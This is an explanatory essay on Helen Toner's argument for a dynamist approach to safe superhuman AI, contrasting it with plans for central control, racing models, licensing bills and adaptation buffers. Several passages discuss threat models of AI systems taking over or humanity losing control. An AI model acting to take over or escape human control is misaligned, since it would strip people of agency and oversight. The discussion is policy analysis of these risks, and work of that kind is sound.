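# Helen Toner's dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI

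## The essay and Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis

"In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" is an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member. It came out on 12 May 2025 in her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025), and the same text appears on the website AI Frontiers as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work, and AI safety is the effort to keep such systems from causing catastrophes. Toner thinks that some policies popular among AI safety advocates respond to real dangers but rely too readily on central control. To reconcile these views, she borrows two terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*: dynamism, for a world that people work out by trial and error, and stasis, for a world that somebody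 plans and controls.

Toner knows the people she criticises well. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of AI safety work. She then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, according to *Helen Toner*, her profile at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She has worked at CSET, a Georgetown think tank that studies AI, chips and biotechnology, since it opened in 2019. When the essay appeared, she directed its strategy and research grants. She became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, as CSET announced in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and has since become executive director.

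People in the technology industry mostly know Toner for voting to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. She was one of four directors who did so, and Altman was back in the job within days. Some of her readers still think the vote was a plot by safety advocates. Toner rejects this in the essay's first footnote, where she writes that the board fired Altman because he was not consistently candid.

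### The disputes of 2023 and 2024

The Altman affair was one episode in what Toner calls the AI safety wars. During 2023 safety advocates pressed governments to act, and for some months their favourite idea was to license the companies that train the most advanced models. Silicon Valley objected loudly. In October of that year the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing the AI that could have saved those people amounts to murder. He also described a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". His list of names for this campaign began with "existential risk", the worry that AI or some other technology could wipe out humanity or cripple it for good, and later included risk management and the precautionary principle. Fortune (2023) called the piece a tirade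 against collectivism, institutions and risk management. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that he had a powerful case about the harm of slowing innovation, but spoiled it by adding a list of enemies.

Toner does not mention Andreessen, but his list includes both of the charges she rejects. The first is that AI safety advocates oppose technology. Toner says the people she knows in the field are nerdy early adopters who are fond of the industrial revolution. The second is that they are "safetyists" who want to remove every risk, whatever the downsides. She says this does not fit either, because AI safety has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its members think in expected values and like bets with a small chance of a huge benefit.

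A critic might discount this insider's testimony, but it explains something the two charges leave puzzling, which is how someone can be cheerful about nearly every new technology and still demand extreme precautions against the one that might kill everybody. Such a person multiplies probabilities by stakes. If that describes safety advocates, their critics probably object to the kind of precautions they ask for, and it helps to have a word for that kind.

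Toner found the word in Postrel's book, which she picked up on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian AI policy analyst. Andreessen also lists Postrel among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto, together with @BasedBeffJezos, the account of a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Yet Postrel says in her introduction that labels like technophile and technophobe are too one-dimensional for the conflict she describes.

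### Postrel's two camps

Postrel edited *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, when she wrote the book. She begins it at Disneyland, which had just rebuilt Tomorrowland, its section about the future, for the third time. Postrel saw the rebuilding as an example of how futures normally come about, with the park proposing something, the public reacting and the park revising it, while critics saw it as a failed prophecy. One of her examples is Autopia, a ride that Walt Disney imagined would teach children the rules of the road. The children smashed all but six of the thirty-six cars, and the park remodelled the ride to keep the cars in their lanes.

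Postrel defines dynamism as "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". By this she means more than change. She means evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation, which produces an order that nobody designed. Stasis is "a regulated, engineered world". Its supporters, whom she calls stasists, come in two kinds that used to be enemies.

Reactionaries value stability and want to bring back a real or imagined past and keep it unchanged. One of Postrel's examples is the environmentalist Kirkpatrick Sale, who ended his speeches by smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Technocrats value control and welcome the future as long as someone is in charge of making it go to plan. Bill Clinton and Al Gore campaigned in 1996 on a promise to build a "bridge to the twenty-first century". Postrel thinks the image is technocratic, since a bridge connects two known points, needs experts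 and blueprints, and cannot move once it is built. In practice the two groups help each other. Technocrats set up boards, permits and licences that they hope will manage change, and reactionaries then use them to stop it.

Postrel added the category of technocrats later. Her first sketch of the idea, a 1990 newspaper article, had only stasis and dynamism, she told Geoff Kabaservice in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (2025). She said today's abundance movement, whose members want America to build far more housing and energy, would count as dynamist under that simpler scheme. Under the scheme in her book, she puts some of the movement's leaders among the technocrats, and one of them, the journalist Ezra Klein, has told her he agrees.

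The second kind of stasist, the technocrat, is the one that matters for Toner's purposes. Hardly any of the people she describes want to return to a world before computers, so they count as stasists only because the term includes technocrats. Toner does not draw the distinction herself, but she quotes Postrel's description of technocracy as a system that makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions, substituting "stasism" in square brackets.

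Postrel argues that planning does worse than trial and error because no central authority can gather all the knowledge it would need. She takes this argument from Friedrich Hayek, as an economist explains in Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024). Each person knows a little about what people need, what resources are available and what a new technique might be good for, mostly as these relate to his or her own circumstances. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but could not write it down for an official. When many people try things and drop what fails, they use what they know without anyone having to collect it. Hiring cleverer or better-meaning experts would not solve the planner's problem, because they would lack this knowledge too.

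Postrel's evidence that this divide cuts across left and right comes mainly from trade and immigration. In 1994 the conservative Pat Buchanan, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly all signed a letter against a world trade agreement. The right feared for national sovereignty and the left for social justice, and both wanted someone to take control. Four years later the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked its members to vote on whether to call for lower immigration. Prominent environmentalists backed the measure because they wanted a smaller population, which allied them with conservatives who wanted fewer foreigners, but the members rejected it by 60 percent to 40. Postrel admits that such alliances are fragile, because stasists agree that the future needs a plan but disagree about which one. Dynamists can work together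 without agreeing on what the future should look like.

### Toner's argument

Toner says outright that AI safety is not inherently stasist. She objects to some of its policies, such as worldwide surveillance, licensing and the hope that a single project will build the technology, and to a more diffuse "vibe". She also credits the field with having become less stasist over the previous year or two. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she described the vibe more exactly. People reason that AI might kill everyone, so a small and trustworthy group must build it, and they treat that conclusion as reassuring. She would like them to be alarmed by it instead, to say that it is terrible if power really has to be concentrated, and to ask what will spread it out again afterwards.

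A follower of Andreessen could agree with nearly all of the argument so far. Toner then departs from the accelerationists by arguing that a problem can be real even if the proposed solutions are bad. She expects safety advocates to object that dynamism is no help to people who are dead or powerless. She accepts this objection and argues that advanced AI itself threatens a dynamic future in at least four ways. People could misuse it to cause a catastrophe, AI systems could take over, a small group of humans could use AI to seize power and keep it, or humanity could gradually give up its ability to steer, without any single moment at which it lost control.

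The third danger can arise without any malfunction. Toner told 80,000 Hours that progress in AI has come from spending more and more money on computing, which only rich companies and governments can afford. She also said that strict regulation, even if well meant, could entrench whoever is already ahead.

These dangers matter to Postrel's theory because they could not be corrected, though Toner leaves this connection largely implicit. Trial and error works when people survive the error and someone still has the power to try something else. Postrel asks whether we regard mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment, and she plainly favors the second view. That view was right for Autopia, but an AI takeover or a dictatorship that nobody can remove would be a permanent disaster. Dynamists therefore have their own reasons to fear such outcomes, even if they don't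 value safety above everything.

Toner's main conclusion is that if the goal is a dynamic future, preventing the worst cases is only the first step. She argues that a world that prevents them by massively concentrating power has not succeeded, because that concentration would also end open-ended experiment. She hopes for a new equilibrium with room for decentralised experiment, creativity and risk-taking, and suspects it will differ from today's liberal democracies as much as they differ from feudalism.

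The conclusion is somewhat weaker than it may sound. An outcome can be a failure without being the worst one available, and people may some day overthrow a tyranny but cannot recover from extinction. Somebody who thinks extinction is likely can therefore accept Toner's whole argument and still choose concentrating power as the lesser evil. She does not weigh the two outcomes in a way that would settle the choice. In the interview, she said that listeners often mistake her for an optimist who thinks spreading power around will be fine, but that she doubts the answer is either to concentrate it or to spread it as widely as possible.

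### The premise about human agency

All of this depends on human agency, people's ability to act and shape what happens, being a core component of dynamism. Toner makes this premise explicit, though Postrel never states it. She thinks it is clear from the book that Postrel would not celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations create, discover and compete while most people cannot take part. By analogy, a world in which AI makes the decisions and humans are dead or disempowered would not be dynamic either, however inventive its economy.

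Postrel's text lends the premise some support. She writes that the evolving future is for humans, and when she describes how its order arises, she talks about people choosing home towns, making medical decisions and inventing new forms of art. But her definition doesn't require humans, since variation, feedback and adaptation could also happen among machines. In her conversation with Kabaservice, she described dynamism as a form of liberalism that puts learning at the centre, ahead of justice and freedom, though it includes those too. A society of superhuman AI systems would presumably learn faster than any human one. The question of whether dynamism needs humans hardly arose in 1998, because only humans were there to create, discover and compete, so a dynamist society necessarily involved human agency.

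Without the premise, dynamism's greatest triumph would be a future in which AI firms invent, trade and go bankrupt at enormous speed while few or no humans remain. Toner says as much in a footnote, where she links such a future to e/acc and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children", and calls it much easier to achieve and much less appealing. Andreessen would not want this future either. He insists that the machines work for us and that humans will always be the masters of technology, but he takes this for granted, while Toner thinks people will have to secure it.

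Postrel's dynamists unite around an open-ended process rather than a particular outcome, but Toner's premise fixes one feature of the outcome by requiring that humans still take part. This restriction is mild because it leaves the rest of the future open. The example of the corporations implies that survival and comfort would not be enough, and that most people need a real chance to take part. Toner gives no more specific threshold, and she declines to address whether post-humans would qualify.

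Toner also doesn't say how to reach such a future. Where readers would expect solutions, she writes, "I don't really have them." She mentions some existing ideas that suit a dynamist, such as transparency rules and outside audits, but she is mainly offering a way of seeing the problem, so that people can criticise the safety community's solutions without forgetting the problems they are meant to solve. She concedes that aiming for dynamism may not differ much from aiming for "human flourishing" or "democracy", but she thinks the word has the advantage of keeping the downsides in view, since decentralisation is messy and taking risks means that some things fail. When 80,000 Hours asked her how the world could get to superhuman AI without handing an absurd amount of power to a few companies or governments, she again said that she didn't really know. Her best hope was that, with luck, the technology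 would develop gradually enough for others to catch up.

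## The plans for central control that Toner criticises

Toner's first example of stasist thinking in AI safety is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophy paper that she calls probably her least favourite on existential risk. Bostrom argues that some inventions might be so dangerous that only worldwide surveillance could protect people from them. She thinks many parts of the AI safety community, though not all, have adopted the paper's tone, in which top-down control is the only answer to a sufficiently dangerous technology.

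### Black balls and worldwide surveillance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck.

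He illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which are hard to build because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and batteries, and the threat of punishment would not stop people who don't care whether they are caught. If even one person in a million were like that, there would be eight thousand of them in a world of eight billion.

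The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

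Bostrom thinks continuous surveillance may be necessary when individuals or small groups can cause a catastrophe, the ingredients are too common to restrict, and some of those people cannot be deterred. He thinks other black balls call for different responses. If a new weapon gave whichever state struck first a decisive advantage, the remedy would be strong global governance, and better domestic surveillance might make war more likely. If billions of people each did a little damage, as with a much worse version of global warming, governments could usually punish offenders afterwards.

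Bostrom's example of such a system is a tag that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI analyses in real time. Officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Governments would need many years to build the system, but a dangerous discovery might give them only days or hours of warning, so in some scenarios they would have to build it beforehand and keep it on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

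Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He doesn't judge whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, and in practice he would start with partial measures, such as background checks in biology laboratories. He also warns, in line with Postrel's thinking, that if a bad ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Toner concedes that she can't tell how much Bostrom is recommending and how much he is only exploring.

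People who hear her criticise the paper often ask what she would do about black balls instead. She answers that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She also objects that a lot of AI safety thinking fixates on solutions to black balls without much concern for the harm those solutions would do if none exist. Finally, she argues that while a few technologies may be purely catastrophic, many more are probably mid-to-dark grey, meaning that their danger depends on wider social conditions, and that it would be a mistake to presume they are black.

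Bostrom would reject the first part, because he thinks surveillance and global governance together could handle most vulnerabilities. But his account of the Cold War gives Toner some support. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, and disarming could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A system to guard against black balls would need much closer cooperation, because with some technologies a single state that refused to watch its citizens could let the catastrophe happen.

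The second part is about expected value, which should appeal to Toner's readers in AI safety. Bostrom says that the strength of his case for control is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But the downsides of control occur in every world where people build the system, including those with no black ball. Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides because he considers them well known, so anyone who bases a policy on his paper still has to add them to the calculation.

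The third part, about grey balls, is the most useful, but it needs some care. Bostrom's definition already makes the danger of a technology depend on society, because a world with better policing or governance could survive inventions that ours could not. He doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He assumes that nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many destructive people it would take to bring civilisation down. Halving the number of destructive people would lower it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That is 5 to 10 percent of a range three to six orders wide, and he expects the risk to fall by about the same percentage.

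This reasoning applies best to the blackest balls. Bostrom also imagines a world where the bomb takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and he thinks most cities would probably survive there. Ordinary police work and the number of organised terrorist groups would matter a great deal in that world. Toner is right that the two cases call for different policies, but she offers no way to tell a dark grey technology from a black one before people have lived with it for a while.

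### One project instead of many

The idea that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps safest with one, is much more common in AI safety than proposals to put cameras around everyone's neck. Toner says it went unquestioned for a long time. If the leading projects came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, without knowing how to make it behave as intended, a handful of them could agree to slow down more easily than twenty could. Governments would also have fewer organisations to watch.

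*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts part of this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

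A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

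*se/μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ/(en)*. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage it gets from carelessness stays the same. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

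As an exception to this result, more competition makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams then cut corners, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the formula for this case gives a risk of about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Transparency, which Toner favours, can increase the risk in the model. If the two fully hostile teams above learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. However, transparency rules usually cover precautions as well as capabilities, and the model gives teams no way to check each other's precautions.

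All these results assume that safety only slows a team down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they told the companies they had turned down, he says, those companies became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a team that cuts safety can lose the talent it needs to win. Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he also says that commercial competition drives a very real race to the bottom.

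Toner's objection is about what happens after the race, a problem she says people who favour a single project usually leave for later. The model leaves it out too. Armstrong and colleagues count a safe AI as a success whoever owns it, so in their model it would not be a disaster if the winner used the AI to rule the world forever.

Domination enters the model indirectly, through enmity, since teams that expect the winner to rule over them have good reason to hate losing. In the simplest version of the model, the risk depends only on the product of enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*), so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Merging American companies into a national project would reduce the number of teams, but it might frighten China and raise enmity enough to cancel the benefit. Amodei's remark that "we must not allow authoritarian states to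 build AI first" suggests that enmity between countries is already high.

A single project would also remove some of the usual protections against those in power. When several companies compete, employees can leave for a rival, and governments can compare what each company tells them. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to obey them, but whoever commanded the only superhuman AI could have it do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. A regulator might find one project easier to inspect but still be unable to make it follow the rules.

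Others had raised similar worries before Toner. She credits Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, who began circulating a draft essay on concentration of power within the AI safety community in mid-2024. Outside that community, Jeremy Howard took the potential power of advanced AI seriously but argued that centralised power was a greater risk than misaligned superintelligence. People in AI safety had talked for longer about the risk that AI could make a totalitarian regime permanent. In Toner's experience, though, they only recently began to treat that risk as a reason to doubt plans for central control.

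### Licensing and its return

In 2023, safety advocates favoured a licensing regime that would have required companies to get the government's permission before training their most advanced models. Its appeal is that a licence applies before any harm occurs, whereas fines and lawsuits come afterwards, when it may be too late. The paper that introduced the idea, *Frontier AI Regulation*, offered it as only one of several options, according to Toner.

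In August 2023 she helped organise two workshops on how such a regime could work. The conclusion was that licensing was not feasible, at least at that time, which did not surprise her. Infeasibility is a separate objection from stasis, since a dynamist would dislike a licensing board even if it worked perfectly.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei gives a reason why the idea faded. AI looked to most policymakers about as mundane as a new consumer app. Nobody knew exactly what form its dangers would take, so good rules would have been hard to write even if governments had wanted them. Safety advocates, including his company, settled for measures such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. By June 2026 he thought these were not enough. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on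 the risks could keep up.

Toner was right in May 2025 to call the push for licensing short-lived, but licensing has since come back. On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill a full-on licensing regime and compare it with two bills in the House of Representatives. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would control.

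| Bill | Who tests the models | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Unlike the 2023 proposal, the MONITOR Act licenses the release of a model but not its training, so a company could still build a dangerous system and use it internally. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies used them, even internally, and would let the government limit the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of its measures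 would take 18 months to come into force.

They also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The vice president said in September that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Roll Call reported that the administration's reviews of new frontier models were voluntary when President Trump set them up by executive order. But the Commerce Department has also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A government can evidently exert considerable central control without a licensing law. A dynamist might prefer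 a law with published standards, because companies would at least know the rules in advance.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

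Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September proposal. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Postrel raises a similar question in her book, where she quotes a reviewer who answered the complaint that nobody is at the wheel of the global economy by asking whom we would want there. But Karpf wants public regulation to restrain the companies, while Postrel doubts that anyone should be in control.

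Toner's concern that strict rules could entrench the leading companies applies more clearly to some of these measures than to others. A costly approval process is easiest for a rich company to get through, but a speed limit on the most advanced models mainly holds back whoever is in front. It would give others time to catch up, which is close to what Toner hopes for. However, the officials who set the limit would have great power over the whole industry, and the companies they regulate would have strong reasons to try to influence them.

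### Theories of victory

People in some AI safety circles ask each other for a "theory of victory", an account of how the transition to advanced AI could end well. Toner says this question is fairly common, though less so than asking for someone's p(doom), the probability they give to catastrophe. She accepts that working backwards from a goal is a reasonable way to plan. But she worries that people fixate on one outcome specified in advance, when the future she hopes for is, in Postrel's words, "dynamic and inherently unstable".

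The answers she has heard give her some grounds for this. The vast majority involve a single project building AGI, whether international, led by the United States or run by the "good" company. If victory means that the right people build AGI first, anything that helps them win looks like progress, including measures that would make them hard to remove later. The question tends to produce single-project answers because a story with one winner is much easier to tell than one in which thousands of institutions adjust to each other.

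*Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an essay for readers who know the technical literature, compares several possible good end states. In one, AI systems do specifically what humans want. People who hold this vision typically expect relatively few big organisations to train AI, though many more would use it. Some see this outcome as the long-term future, but more see it as a safe way to reach a different one.

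Many different arrangements could meet Toner's own goal, which is for humans to keep their agency. A theory of victory could also set a goal that many arrangements would meet. For instance, it might require that people can still remove whoever controls the most powerful AI, but leave open who that is and what they build with it.

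## Dynamist rules, adaptation buffers and defensive technology

Dynamists leave people to find out for themselves what the future should look like, but can still recommend rules for them to live under in the meantime. Postrel's book lists five characteristics of such rules, and Toner names some AI policies that fit them.

| Postrel's rules, in plain words | Policies Toner matches to them |
|---|---|
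| 1. People can act on what they themselves know, alone or in groups | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| 2. The rules cover simple, general units that people can combine in many ways | None |
| 3. People can make lasting promises that others can understand and enforce | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits |
| 4. The rules protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
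| 5. A general framework leaves room for groups to set up more specific, competing rules | Outside audits |

If a company has to publish what its model can do and how it tested it, customers and rivals can act on this information, and critics can check whether the company kept its word. Whistleblowers can supply facts the company left out. Outside auditors also help make promises credible. Toner thinks auditing could count as one of Postrel's nested frameworks, presumably because several firms could develop their own methods under one general law.

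Nothing on her list matches the second rule. Contract law fits that rule well, since it covers almost any agreement and did not need rewriting when people began to sell software. AI laws are often much more specific. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, thought the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the time. He pointed out in *d/acc* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a state-of-the-art model for only $6 million.

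An audit scheme can fit some of the rules and break others. The revised FRONTIER Act, for example, relies on independent testers but sets no binding safety standards. This fits the first rule, because each company could largely decide for itself how to make a model safe, and it fits the fifth if the testers can compete. Critics would also benefit if someone published the results. The bill fits the third rule less well, because a company may not know beforehand which models the government would block as dangerous. It also fits the second poorly, because it singles out one kind of technology. The MONITOR Act breaks the first rule because its approval requirement turns the test into a permit.

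Toner thinks the value of open-weight models is obvious to a dynamist. Anyone can download, run, study and modify their trained parameters without asking the developer. Her one narrow exception is for frontier models, the most advanced ones, which she thinks should face some "precautionary friction" before a company releases them openly.

She doesn't defend the exception at length, but it follows from the idea that trial and error depends on people being able to correct their errors. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people around the world have copied. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) finds that open weights allow more open research and testing but also make some risks harder to manage, because people can modify the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness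 based on a risk assessment and on how safe a model has proved to be. Whether a dynamist could accept such tiers depends a good deal on who does the assessing, since requiring a government board to approve every release would turn friction into licensing.

### Adaptation buffers

In April 2025, a month before her essay on dynamism, Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it for good. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard the weights of models that criminals could misuse, and build safeguards into the models. Toner agrees with them that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that a single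 success could kill thousands or millions.

She disagrees because of how costs behave. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first cost $100 million will cost $1 million after

log 100 / log *r* years.

That is about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold. These rates are illustrations, and Toner doesn't give any. The DeepSeek model cost about a seventeenth of SB-1047's threshold, a drop that would take about two and a half years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. The threshold is only a rough guide to what leading models cost, so the comparison can't show how fast costs are actually falling.

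Toner illustrates the consequence by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Bostrom used a similar thought experiment to argue for surveillance, but nobody in his version has a defence against the bomb. Toner thinks people can do a good deal to defend themselves against attacks that use AI, if they start early enough.

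Toner calls the time society has to adapt to a dangerous capability the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that the capability will become widely available, and it ends when that happens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already recommended adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), defining it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and Toner adds a deadline for doing so.

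During the buffer, governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have anything as good. To defend against engineered diseases, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. She says she is not an expert in either field and that these are only examples.

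Developers can delay the end of the adaptation buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting better, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a bioweapon.

The first method now provides little time to adapt. In April 2025 Toner put the lag between frontier models and openly available equivalents at months or years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have since put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Few hospitals could overhaul their computer systems in that time, so most of the buffer has to come from foresight.

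OpenAI gave early warning of one danger when it wrote, in describing its research agent Deep Research, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun, so by December 2026 it had been running for at least twenty months. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability and its capacity to cope and adapt, which could show whether governments are using such time well.

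Toner concedes that adaptation buffers might not be enough. A buffer might be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some defences might be too hard to put in place. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would not be optimistic. She still thinks that using whatever buffers are available will do more good than restricting access.

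That argument is convincing where a defence exists and controls would soon fail anyway. It is less convincing for an attack that nobody can afford to defend against, because even imperfect controls might be worth having for the extra years they provided. Some people have suggested to Toner that the best models can defend against anything less advanced. She thinks this will work in some cases but is only one part of adaptation.

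Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to such machines. She therefore finds some of the measures in Hendrycks's paper promising when they target the frontier. Export controls, for example, can limit how many organisations build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they cannot stop someone from stacking eight in a basement.

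Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. When she presses them, they often say they want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity was an early test of the idea. Anthropic released its Mythos model in stages, giving defenders access first through a programme called Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

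By November, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and in Java, which many big companies rely on. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations hurried to install the fixes and that some of their systems failed as a result. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed this patching for an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November, when some systems did "not come back up".

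Other outages that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that hackers caused them, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own. It would therefore be wrong to blame the whole series on adapting to AI. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more frightening because they weren't attacks.

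According to the same news report, Google found that hackers were using language models to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Publishing a fix therefore starts a second and probably much shorter buffer for everyone who has not yet installed it. Organisations that take time to test the patch risk being attacked in the meantime, but rushing the installation could cause an outage. Toner's essay does not discuss this difficulty. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the reporters that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

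According to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) in *Load-Bearing*, operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Some of the organisations that most need to strengthen their defences are therefore adding AI systems that also need protection.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Toner also favours differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. She treats the term as another name for defensive acceleration (d/acc) and admits she can't easily map the idea onto Postrel's five rules.

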